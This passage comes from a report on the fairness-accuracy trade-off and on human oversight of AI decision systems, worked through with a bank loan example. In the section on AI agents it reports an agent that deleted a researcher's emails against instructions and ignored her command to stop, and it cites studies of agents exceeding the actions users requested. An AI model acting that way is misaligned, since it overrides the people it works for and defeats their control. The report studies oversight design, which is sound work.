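A perfectly accurate system would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B. Closing that gap with the fewest errors would mean approving 800 people in group B who would not repay, so accuracy could be no higher than 92%. Laufer and colleagues give a general formula for this limit and argue that it seldom matters, because few real systems are accurate enough to reach it. The bank's system is well below it, at 87.2%. The limit therefore doesn't rule out an equally accurate system with no gap, though the application data may not contain enough information to build one.

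The best-known evidence that fairness can be nearly free comes from public services. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four problems in which an organisation could help or inspect only a limited number of cases:

- mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Kansas;
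- housing inspections in San Jose;
- support for pupils likely to drop out in El Salvador;
- help for school fundraising appeals likely to fail.

In each, the models found a larger share of the cases that needed attention in one group than in another. In Kansas, the share of at-risk people the chosen models found was 40% to 100% higher among white people than among black people. The team set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise these shares, then tested the cut-offs on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, and the share of selected cases that needed attention changed by less than one percentage point.

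This is strong evidence for cases where an organisation picks a short list of people to help, but it has little bearing on the bank's gap in approval rates. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised the true-positive rate, which is already 90% in both of the bank's groups. Their adjustment would leave the bank's decisions unchanged, so it would have no downside, but approval rates would stay at 76% and 62%.

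Later studies have found that improving fairness sometimes reduces accuracy, but not always. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that randomly altering training images improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets, while methods that add a fairness penalty during training had more pronounced trade-offs. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studied data in tables, which is closer to the data in loan applications, and found that the most accurate of the new pre-trained models were also the most unfair. Among the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness, the trade-off was almost linear, so equal gains in fairness reduced accuracy by about the same amount each time.

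Overall accuracy can also hide which group loses when bias is reduced. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight bias-reduction methods on 44 tasks, including credit decisions. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose strongly in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, while the advantaged group's fell strongly in 31.3% to 62.5%. When they applied the best method to the disadvantaged group alone, that group gained, the other lost nothing, and overall accuracy was similar to applying it to everyone. They call this result preliminary, and it requires a lender that can approve more people in total. If the bank could make only 7,040 loans, statistical parity would move 336 of them from group A to group B.

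### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An organisation can also look for a fairer model among those that are about equally accurate, since these may approve different numbers of people from each group. In US law, a model that serves the lender's purpose equally well but with less disparity is a less discriminatory alternative.

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple way to find a model with a smaller gap in selection rates. They retrained a model on random samples of its training data, compared up to 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap, and measured the result on separate data. On census income data, the gap shrank by 4.5 percentage points for a decision tree and by about one point for a random forest. The random forest also became slightly more useful by the study's measure, but a logistic regression became less useful as its gap shrank. On German credit data, which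 had only 1,000 records and a small initial gap, the search made no reliable difference.

A search like this probably won't close a 14-point gap, but it takes little more than computing time. A wider search may reduce the gap further. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes comparing different types of model as well as versions of one type, and uses mortgage lending as its example. The bank already plans to compare several models for accuracy, so it would only need to record each model's results by group.

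An organisation also has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for a smaller gap between groups. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 specialists in US consumer finance, including lenders' staff and regulators. Some firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others accepted no loss. One interviewee asked why a firm that lets a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it would refuse the same loss for fairness. A bank that already has a tolerance for ageing models could use that figure as a starting point for deciding how much accuracy to give up.

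It is also hard to know when to stop searching, since one more attempt might always find a fairer model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a procedure for showing that a firm has searched enough. Legal pressure to search has weakened in the United States. After the interviews, the federal consumer finance regulator removed disparate impact from Regulation B, although Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the underlying statute still prohibits it.

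### Why deleting the protected trait is not enough

Removing ethnic origin or sex from the data may not avoid these choices, though many organisations hope it will. Even without a field for group membership, the loan model could produce approval rates of 76% and 62%, because its other inputs differ between the groups.

Those inputs can also stand in for the trait, as a postcode can for ethnic origin. US lenders often lack data on race, so for their fairness tests they estimate it from surnames and addresses, using a method the regulator has described. They look for stand-ins by sorting a model's inputs into green, yellow and red lists, or by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. Several people whom Black and colleagues interviewed said removing inputs one at a time no longer works for complex models. A likely reason is that the remaining inputs together still carry the same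 information.

Deleting the trait everywhere also makes the problem impossible to measure. It is better to keep the trait out of the model's inputs but let a separate team use it for testing, within the limits of data protection law. However, in some US firms with this arrangement, developers learned that their model had failed but were not allowed to see the analysis, so they did not know what to change.

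Using the trait in the decision itself is riskier. Separate cut-offs worked well for Rodolfa and colleagues, but a bank that used them would treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their group. US law forbids lenders from basing decisions on traits such as race or sex. A European bank would need legal advice before trying this, even if its supplier allowed the change.

### Who should choose the measure

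In practice, often nobody chooses a fairness measure. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who work on AI projects across 23 countries. Only three used explicit fairness measures, while 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. Sixteen left fairness out when it competed with performance or deadlines, and only four reported that managers helped to interpret fairness requirements. One participant said that a model with over 80% accuracy was fair. The sample is small and contains many researchers, but it shows what a buyer may get if it leaves the choice to the supplier's developers.

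Boufaied and colleagues recommend that developers, subject experts, managers, policymakers and lawyers agree on a definition of fairness early. In the bank, the head of lending and the credit committee should still make the final decision together, because the choice moves money and loans between groups of people. Technical staff can calculate what each option would cost, but they have no special authority to say who should bear that cost.

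But managers have their own interests. In the US firms, the fairness team usually advised and the business side decided, sometimes rejecting a fairer model as too expensive. The bank should therefore let its legal or compliance staff object in writing, and require the head of lending to record the reasons for overruling an objection.

The bank should also ask the people affected which fairness measure they prefer, since their preferences may differ from the experts'. In *I think this is fair* (2025), stakeholders most often chose counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. According to the study, AI experts often prefer measures that are easier to implement, such as statistical parity. Consultation can also show which groups the bank has forgotten to compare. One engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders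 mostly tested for race and sex, although the law protects other traits too.

The choice of measure should depend mainly on the harm that errors do. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the main concern should be people who are missed when a programme helps, and people who are wrongly selected when it punishes. A loan is closer to help, so the bank has a good case for requiring that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in both groups, within a stated tolerance. Its present system already meets that requirement. The bank would still have to justify the 14-point gap in approval rates, and it would help to document a search for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. If the bank found that its repayment records were unfair to group B, it would have to give the gap in approval rates more weight and accept some of the drawbacks of reducing it.

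## What does effective human control consist of?

Whichever model and fairness measure the bank chooses, its system will still refuse some people who would have repaid. In the loan example, it refuses 720 such applicants a year, and the bank relies on a caseworker to spot them. The Polish employment offices also had caseworkers in this role, but their presence made little difference.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions. First, she must have the power to change the system or its effects. Second, she must know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Third, she must have enough self-control to decide freely and stay attentive enough to act on her decision. Fourth, she must intend to do the job properly. Strength in one condition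 does not make up for the lack of another, so a caseworker who has a perfect explanation of a refusal but no way to override it cannot oversee the system effectively.

On this account, power, knowledge and self-control together also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A bank that denies a caseworker one of them can't fairly blame her for the errors she misses. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough, so each organisation has to work out for itself how to put the conditions into practice.

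### Authority, information, time and freedom to disagree

An overseer can have formal authority but no practical power. Sterz and colleagues call such powers "pseudo-options". Their examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace where the overseer's actions are ignored by default. The EDPS describes the case of Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how it used the algorithm.

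The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists arrangements that an auditor can verify. The operator's authority to override the system is written into her task description, the override command is easy to reach, and a formal procedure lets her halt the whole system without reprisal if she suspects a wider fault.

On the overseer's information, *Keeping an Eye on AI* considers whether she has the relevant signs of trouble, notices them, and interprets them correctly. With the self-employed applicant, the bank could fail at any of these points. The caseworker's screen might not show his recorded income, or might show it among forty other figures, where she could easily miss it. Or she might see €1,400 and believe it, because nobody told her that the data feed sometimes misses second accounts. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the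 AI Act mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. Understanding the input can matter just as much, and in this applicant's case the problem lay entirely there.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* also gives the example of a hiring system that scores recorded job interviews. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager who saw only the score couldn't tell a weak answer from a bad recording, so she gets a tool that warns her about transcription errors and audio quality. A technician watches the scores by group, and a compliance officer judges whether any differences are unfair. The manager can ignore a score, while the other two can stop the evaluation software. Writing these roles down showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

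It is easier to check whether an overseer has enough time than whether she has enough authority. The EDPS checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift and for operators to have no other tasks while they oversee. The bank's 2,960 refusals come to about 12 per working day, or three hours of work at 15 minutes each. A caseworker with a full day of other duties can't do that, regardless of her job description. She also needs the skill to judge a loan application herself. Sterz and colleagues recommend training in which overseers encounter real system errors, and the checklist also calls for regular tests of how well operators decide without the system.

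Even a skilled caseworker with enough time may keep quiet if disagreeing with the system is risky. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Paperwork can also deter her, because accepting is easier if the bank requires a written report after every override and nothing after an acceptance. The bank still needs recorded reasons to audit overrides, so it could ask her for one line of explanation whether she accepts or overrides.

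Her other duties can also interfere with her oversight of the software. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates, and who may see these duties as conflicting. At the bank, a target for files closed per day would reward her for agreeing quickly with the software.

### Meaningful human control

These conditions mostly concern the person doing the overseeing, whereas meaningful human control, an idea familiar from debates about military systems, covers the whole arrangement of people and machines. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) sets out for developers. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs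 or works with the system to properly understand, both technically and morally, what it can do and what effects it may have.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were that reason different. The self-employed applicant's real income is a good reason to lend to him. But the data feed leaves out his second account, so the money in it can't change the output. The system therefore fails to track his real income, however accurate it is on average.

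A system can also respond well to immediate reasons but badly to broader ones. Baum and colleagues repeat the example of a self-driving car that slows, merges and yields correctly but ignores its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a loan system could assess each application competently but work against a public bank's purpose of serving people other lenders neglect. This would not be visible in any single file, so a caseworker who met all four of Sterz's conditions might still miss it.

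Philosophers disagree about whose reasons should count. If a head of lending cares only about profit, a system that responds only to profit would match her reasons fully. Baum and colleagues therefore count reasons that apply to a person because of her role, whether or not she cares about them. The ban on discrimination would be one such reason for a head of lending.

The tracing condition stops an organisation from blaming the software. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a debate over how to divide responsibility between operators and designers. In that debate, if the operator was not at fault, responsibility may pass to designers who failed to understand the system. The bank can prepare for such a dispute by recording who understands each part of the system. If nobody at the bank or the supplier can explain why the feed omits some accounts, a caseworker's signature on every letter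 doesn't satisfy the condition.

### The draft European standard

Philosophical conditions give suppliers little practical guidance for building a system. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight under the AI Act in more technical terms. DIN, the German standards institute, released the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as intended mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

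DIN sells the draft but publishes its contents list for free. The list names three families of measures and four functions for intervening. Its headings do not give the requirements, so the examples here are only illustrations from the bank.

| Heading in the draft | Possible example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A senior caseworker rereads a sample of last month's refusals |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The software alerts staff when an applicant's recorded and declared incomes differ widely |
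| Continuous monitoring | An employee watches refusals as they appear and can hold the letters |
| Disregard | The caseworker sets the output aside and assesses the application from the beginning |
| Override | She replaces "decline" with "approve" |
| Reverse | The bank withdraws a refusal it has already sent |
| Safe state transition | The system stops producing results, and new applications wait for staff |

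The bank has to match the measures to the functions. If it relies on retrospective review, for example, an override button is of little use, because the letters have gone out by the time anyone reads the files. It needs a way to reverse refusals and contact the applicants.

The contents list also has headings for reaction time, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Suppose the bank sends its refusals at six each evening. Checking the usual 12 takes three hours, which fits into the day. But if a fault in the data feed raises the number to 120, the same staff face 30 hours of work on the day when checking matters most. The bank could have the software hold all letters once refusals pass 30 in a day. A lender that promises an answer within two seconds has no time for a person to check it, so it has to rely on limits set beforehand and corrections made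 afterwards.

Awareness of automation bias and testing for it have separate headings. To test for it, the bank could add a few invented applications with known errors to a caseworker's queue and count how many she catches. The EDPS checklist recommends regular exercises like this, provided they don't affect real people or make operators perform worse.

DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is the German edition of the draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 42105, which was open for comment until 16 February 2026.

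### Deferral and the hardest cases

One way to save staff time is deferral, in which the system leaves some cases, usually uncertain ones, for a person to decide. The bank might automatically approve applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is above 90%, automatically decline those below 60%, and send the rest to a caseworker. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to staff.

Sterz and colleagues describe a version called conformal prediction. The software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, limiting people to the proposed answers made the combined decisions more accurate. This helps a doctor who can choose among three likely diagnoses instead of fifty, but it doesn't help the bank's caseworker, because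 a set with more than one answer would contain both of her options, approve and decline.

Suppose the bank's 10,000 applications divide like this:

| | Cases | System wrong | System's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System confident | 8,000 | 480 | 94% |
| System unsure, case deferred | 2,000 | 800 | 60% |
| All cases | 10,000 | 1,280 | 87.2% |

Caseworkers now receive only the cases in which the available data are thin or conflict. The software would get only 60% of these cases right. If caseworkers get 70% right, their decisions raise overall accuracy to 89.2%. But a manager who compares their 70% with the software's 94% may conclude that they are worse than the software.

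They may not reach 70%. A caseworker who sees the same fields as the model has little basis for a better guess. She needs information the model lacks, for example from recent bank statements or a phone call to the applicant, and getting it takes time. Hard cases may also need more than the 15 minutes that would be enough for an average case.

Deferral also does not catch the 480 confident mistakes. The self-employed applicant could easily be among them, because the model can classify an income of €1,400 with high confidence. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases automatically, since a system may register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for referring the case to staff. It suggests that a benefits system should alert staff when income records conflict with what a person declared. If the applicant had declared €2,300, that rule would have sent his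 file to a caseworker even though the model's confidence was high.

### What review costs

The bank could instead have a caseworker review every refusal. At 15 minutes each, the 2,960 refusals would take 740 hours a year. Suppose she reverses 40% of the 720 wrong refusals and 10% of the 2,240 correct ones. She would then approve 288 good loans and 224 bad ones, and accuracy would rise from 87.2% to 87.8%.

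The bank still loses €332,800, even before paying the caseworker. At the earlier prices, the 288 good loans earn it €115,200 and the 224 bad ones cost it €448,000. Although her error rate is only 10%, it applies to three times as many cases as her 40% success rate.

Making fewer mistaken reversals would help much more than finding more of the wrong refusals. Even if she found all 720 wrong refusals, those loans would earn €288,000, less than the bad loans cost. If she still corrected 40% of the wrong refusals but reversed no more than about 2.6% of the right ones, the bank would at least break even before staff costs. At present only 56% of the loans she adds are good, and the bank needs five in six to break even. It could therefore tell her to reverse a refusal only when a document shows that the system relied on wrong or incomplete data.

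It could also choose the cases better. Suppose that 360 of the 600 refused applicants closest to the cut-off would have repaid, and that the caseworker's two rates stay the same. The table compares three options, with staff time at €40 an hour.

| | All refusals | 600 refusals nearest the cut-off | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 740 | 150 | 1,760 |
| Correct changes | 288 good loans added | 144 good loans added | 224 bad loans stopped |
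| Mistaken changes | 224 bad loans added | 24 bad loans added | 648 good loans lost |
| Result before staff costs | −€332,800 | +€9,600 | +€188,800 |
| Result after staff costs | −€362,400 | +€3,600 | +€118,400 |

Reviewing the 600 borderline refusals roughly pays for itself, but only if the caseworker is as accurate on hard cases as on easy ones. If she wrongly reversed 20% of the correct refusals in this group instead of 10%, the bank would lose about €44,000.

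Reviewing approvals is the most profitable option, but it would harm applicants the most. It would deny loans to 648 people who would have repaid and reduce accuracy to 83%. A bank that chose its human control by profit alone would therefore have its caseworkers review approvals, which would protect the bank but not help the people whom the system wrongly refused. To justify reviewing all refusals at these error rates, the bank would have to value each correctly reversed refusal at about €1,660 instead of €400. A public bank might value access to credit that highly, but it would also have to consider the 224 people left with debts they can't pay.

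The relative cost of errors also matters. The same caseworker would break even, before staff costs, if a bad loan cost about 1.3 times what a good one earns. An employer choosing whom to interview may be in that position, because interviewing an unsuitable candidate takes only an hour or so. Fixing the data feed may be a better investment for the bank than any of these reviews. The EDPS checklist treats a need for frequent human intervention as a sign of poor design, and advises against using such a system until it is fixed.

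Profit alone can't determine whether a lender reviews refusals, because consumer borrowers have a right to human review on request. Those who ask can also send in evidence, which should make their cases easier to judge than refusals a caseworker selects.

### When an AI agent takes many actions

All these calculations assume one decision per applicant. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps towards a goal by itself, so there is no single decision for a person to check. Suppose an agent at the bank requests documents, searches registers, emails applicants and updates files, taking 20 actions per application. Approving all 200,000 actions a year at 30 seconds each would take about 1,670 hours, more than twice as long as reviewing every refusal.

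People also stop reading what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which develop agents, identify this "approval fatigue" as a core weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the request for approval didn't make clear what would happen. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorised whatever code the script contained.

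Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight can wear down the overseer. People who hand over more of their work get less practice at it and become less able to notice when the agent goes wrong. Mitchell et al. recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skill in the underlying work. They base their argument on earlier research and don't test these remedies with agents.

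The bank can sort actions in advance so that a person doesn't have to approve every one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, based on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. At the bank, the agent could search a register freely, would need approval to close an application, and could never alter a recorded income.

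Writing rules for an AI agent in advance can give people less control than approving each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on automated review, and the third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But the people who wrote them blocked a smaller share of the overreach, 20.1 percentage points below those who approved each action, and didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

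Most participants had put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. A bank's trained staff might do better, since the participants were supervising everyday tasks in a simulation and the three designs differed in several ways. Still, the result suggests the bank should settle as many actions as it can with "allow" or "never", and keep "ask" for the few where a person has something to judge.

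The bank also has to enforce its rules outside the agent's instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. An agent whose account has no permission to change income records can't change them, even if it doesn't follow its instructions.

Permissions cover single actions, while some harm appears only across many of them. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students who need supervision, which she would never have wanted. They propose that the person in charge set out four things before the agent starts, then inspect what it did and revise them. For the bank, these might be:

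- purposes, such as completing each file within five working days;
- limits on authority, such as never sending a refusal;
- broader considerations, such as making the process no harder for people with irregular incomes;
- triggers for handing over to a person, such as documents that contradict each other.

Baum and colleagues hold that the person who sets these terms must answer for the results even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. They also concede that the terms are only a statement of intent if no mechanism makes the agent follow them. Their proposal is philosophical, and the results of Yan's experiment are a reason to test it before relying on it.

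*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners already combine limits set in advance, live supervision and later review, and vary the amount of oversight with risk, trust and time pressure. The bank could do the same by having staff approve the agent's plan for unusual applications, confirm any action that is hard to undo, and inspect the overall pattern each week. That inspection should include applicants who gave up, because they do not appear among the bank's refusals. For example, the agent might keep asking self-employed people for one more document until some abandon their applications, even if each request is reasonable.

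## Does human review catch wrong and unfair outputs?

The value of review at the bank depends on how many wrong refusals a caseworker reverses and how many correct ones she reverses by mistake. The loan example assumed that she reverses 40% of wrong refusals and 10% of correct ones. Researchers have measured such rates in experiments and studied the results of review in working organisations. Reviewers often change far more than 10% of correct outputs.

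### A fair AI, a discriminatory AI and no AI

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre closely resembles the bank's situation because it combined explanations, human control and a test of fairness. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment's three stages.

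First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. As a proxy for job performance, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units, and decided how much to repay.

The team then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The discriminatory models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from 0.917 to 0.845 in lending and from 0.913 to 0.845 in hiring. The team had first tried bias-correction software, but could not protect both traits well enough at the same time. All four figures may be too high, because the team had no separate data to test the finished models on.

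In the last stage, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between two applicants twelve times. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the discriminatory one. Their pay depended partly on how well an applicant they chose had done. Those with an AI saw a grade from "− −" to "+ +" for each characteristic, based on LIME explanations, and an overall grade. Those with the discriminatory AI could see a man receive "+ +" for his gender and a woman "− −" for hers. The team had also told them that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

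The professionals nevertheless followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, and rated the two as equally fair and accurate. They followed neither closely. When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see the main problem as aversion to the AI's advice rather than automation bias.

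Even this weak influence affected the groups' chances. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the same experiment, professionals without AI chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time, and an applicant from the other country over a compatriot only about 46% or 47% of the time. The fair AI removed the preference for women. The discriminatory AI, which favoured men, reversed it, though in the longer report this reversal appears mainly among male professionals.

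The results for nationality were worse. The discriminatory AI favoured Germans and led professionals to choose fewer Italians. The fair AI ignored nationality, but German professionals who used it were as biased against Italians as those who had no AI. A bank that buys a fair model can therefore still make unfair decisions if its staff are biased.

The longer report also compares the professionals' choices with the AI's own:

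| | Lending: units repaid | Hiring: sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Discriminatory AI's own choices | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Fair AI's own choices | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals did no better than chance without an AI, and having one hardly helped. Always following the fair AI would have produced better results than the professionals achieved with the discriminatory one. In lending, leaving out gender and nationality reduced the AI's result by 4.9 units, and the professionals' departures from the fair AI's advice reduced it by another 7.7. In hiring, the reductions were 3.6 sums from leaving out the two traits and 1.3 from the professionals' departures. The comparison probably overstates the AI's performance, because the AI chose among the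 same 528 people whose results were used to train it.

The experiment can't show whether explanations help, because everyone who had an AI also saw its explanations. Only a few euros were at stake, and adding up numbers is a poor substitute for real work. The professionals also had no information that the AI lacked, whereas the bank's caseworker can consider information outside the model's data.

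The thirteen participants interviewed afterwards wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They believed they were better than an AI at judging soft qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview. People who said they relied on the AI did not follow it significantly more often than others, so the bank should measure reliance from its records instead of asking its staff.

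EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research centre's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for reviewers who have only the information given to the model, but it is weaker evidence about reviewers who can investigate a case.

### When people and AI do better together

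Review makes decisions more accurate only if it removes more errors than it adds. Let a be the share of outputs that are correct, r the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and e the share of correct outputs that she changes by mistake. Then:

accuracy after review = a · (1 − e) + (1 − a) · r

Review raises accuracy only if r / e is greater than a / (1 − a). For all 10,000 of the bank's decisions, a / (1 − a) is 0.872 / 0.128, or 6.8. A caseworker who reviewed every decision and wrongly changed 10% of the correct ones would therefore have to fix 68% of the errors to keep accuracy the same. Among the refusals alone, the ratio of correct to wrong outputs is only 3.1, which is why fixing 40% of the errors and wrongly changing 10% of the correct outputs improved accuracy there. The requirement becomes harder to meet as software improves. If the system were 95% accurate, r would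 have to be more than 19 times e.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than both when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. They also did worse on decision-making tasks than on tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

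A bank that compares its caseworkers' results with and without the system may therefore see an improvement and miss that the system alone would have done better. It also needs to measure the system's results alone to know whether caseworkers' involvement makes decisions worse, and by how much, even if the right to human review obliges it to keep some caseworkers.

### Explanations and agreement with the AI

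Explanations do not always help reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an influential early test, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The 2026 paper also cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations added no further improvement.

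Mishra and colleagues' own experiment, with 240 people, also supports this. Participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the advice, while others also saw a written explanation, separate assessments based on the photographs and the technical details, or both.

Explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points. People who had them accepted correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without them), but were no better at rejecting wrong advice (37.7% compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Because most of the advice was correct, agreeing more often was enough to raise accuracy. With a less accurate AI, the same change in behaviour could have lowered accuracy.

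The separate assessments had a clearer drawback, because they reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants took agreement between the two assessments as a sign that the advice was right, although the study deliberately used cars for which agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the assessments disagreed, people's decisions didn't change. A bank that displays an outside credit score beside its own model's score could have the same problem, especially if both scores use the same faulty income figure.

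An experiment with logic questions had a much better result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. In a separate study, 100 people solved visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel. The table compares the two studies with the used-car experiment.

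| Task and display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 75% |
| Used cars, separate assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 75% |
| Visual puzzles, with AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 60% |
| Visual puzzles, with probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 60% |
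| Logic questions, advice only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Logic questions, with AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 60% |

People who saw the AI's explanations of the logic questions were clearly more accurate than the AI alone. They accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Explanations written by human experts helped much less, and people who saw them were 55.5% accurate. On the visual puzzles, the differences between displays were small enough to be due to chance.

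A likely reason is that readers can check an explanation of a logic question step by step against the text, while an explanation of a visual pattern is harder to verify. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely on an AI more appropriately when they can check its claims themselves. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation as well left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made people more confident.

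The result for logic questions comes from only 20 people per display, and the software tested was far less accurate than the bank's. If caseworkers achieved the same rates on all 10,000 loan decisions, accuracy would fall from 87.2% to 83.9%. If they reviewed only the refusals, they would overturn 342 wrong ones and 242 right ones, and accuracy would rise to 88.2%. Even with the best explanations in these experiments, the bank would have to choose carefully which cases to review.

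### Recruiters, admissions officers and judges

Laboratory participants have little time and no professional reputation to protect, so evidence from real decisions matters more. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software gave recruiters a list of 100 candidates. Recruiters could use the list and then search the CV database themselves, or ignore the list and only search. The database hid names, photographs and gender.

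The study divided women's selection rate by men's, a form of the disparate impact ratio. For recruiters who ignored the list, the ratio was 0.813. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. For recruiters who used both the list and their own searches, it was 0.854, the most equal result of the three.

However, recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed in kind from those where they ignored it. The software's own ratio was 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters used its list and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 for the rest. The software's lists therefore seem to have been less equal for the vacancies where recruiters ignored them, before any recruiter was involved. This difference of about 0.03 could account for much of the 0.04 advantage of using both methods.

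A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters used the list, the software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, but the candidates they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791. The recruiters reduced the imbalance without seeing anyone's gender, but did not remove it. The study doesn't show whether the people they contacted were better qualified or got the jobs.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test at a US university. The researchers built two models that predicted admission about equally well. The models scored applicants from one to ten, and their scores differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers would see.

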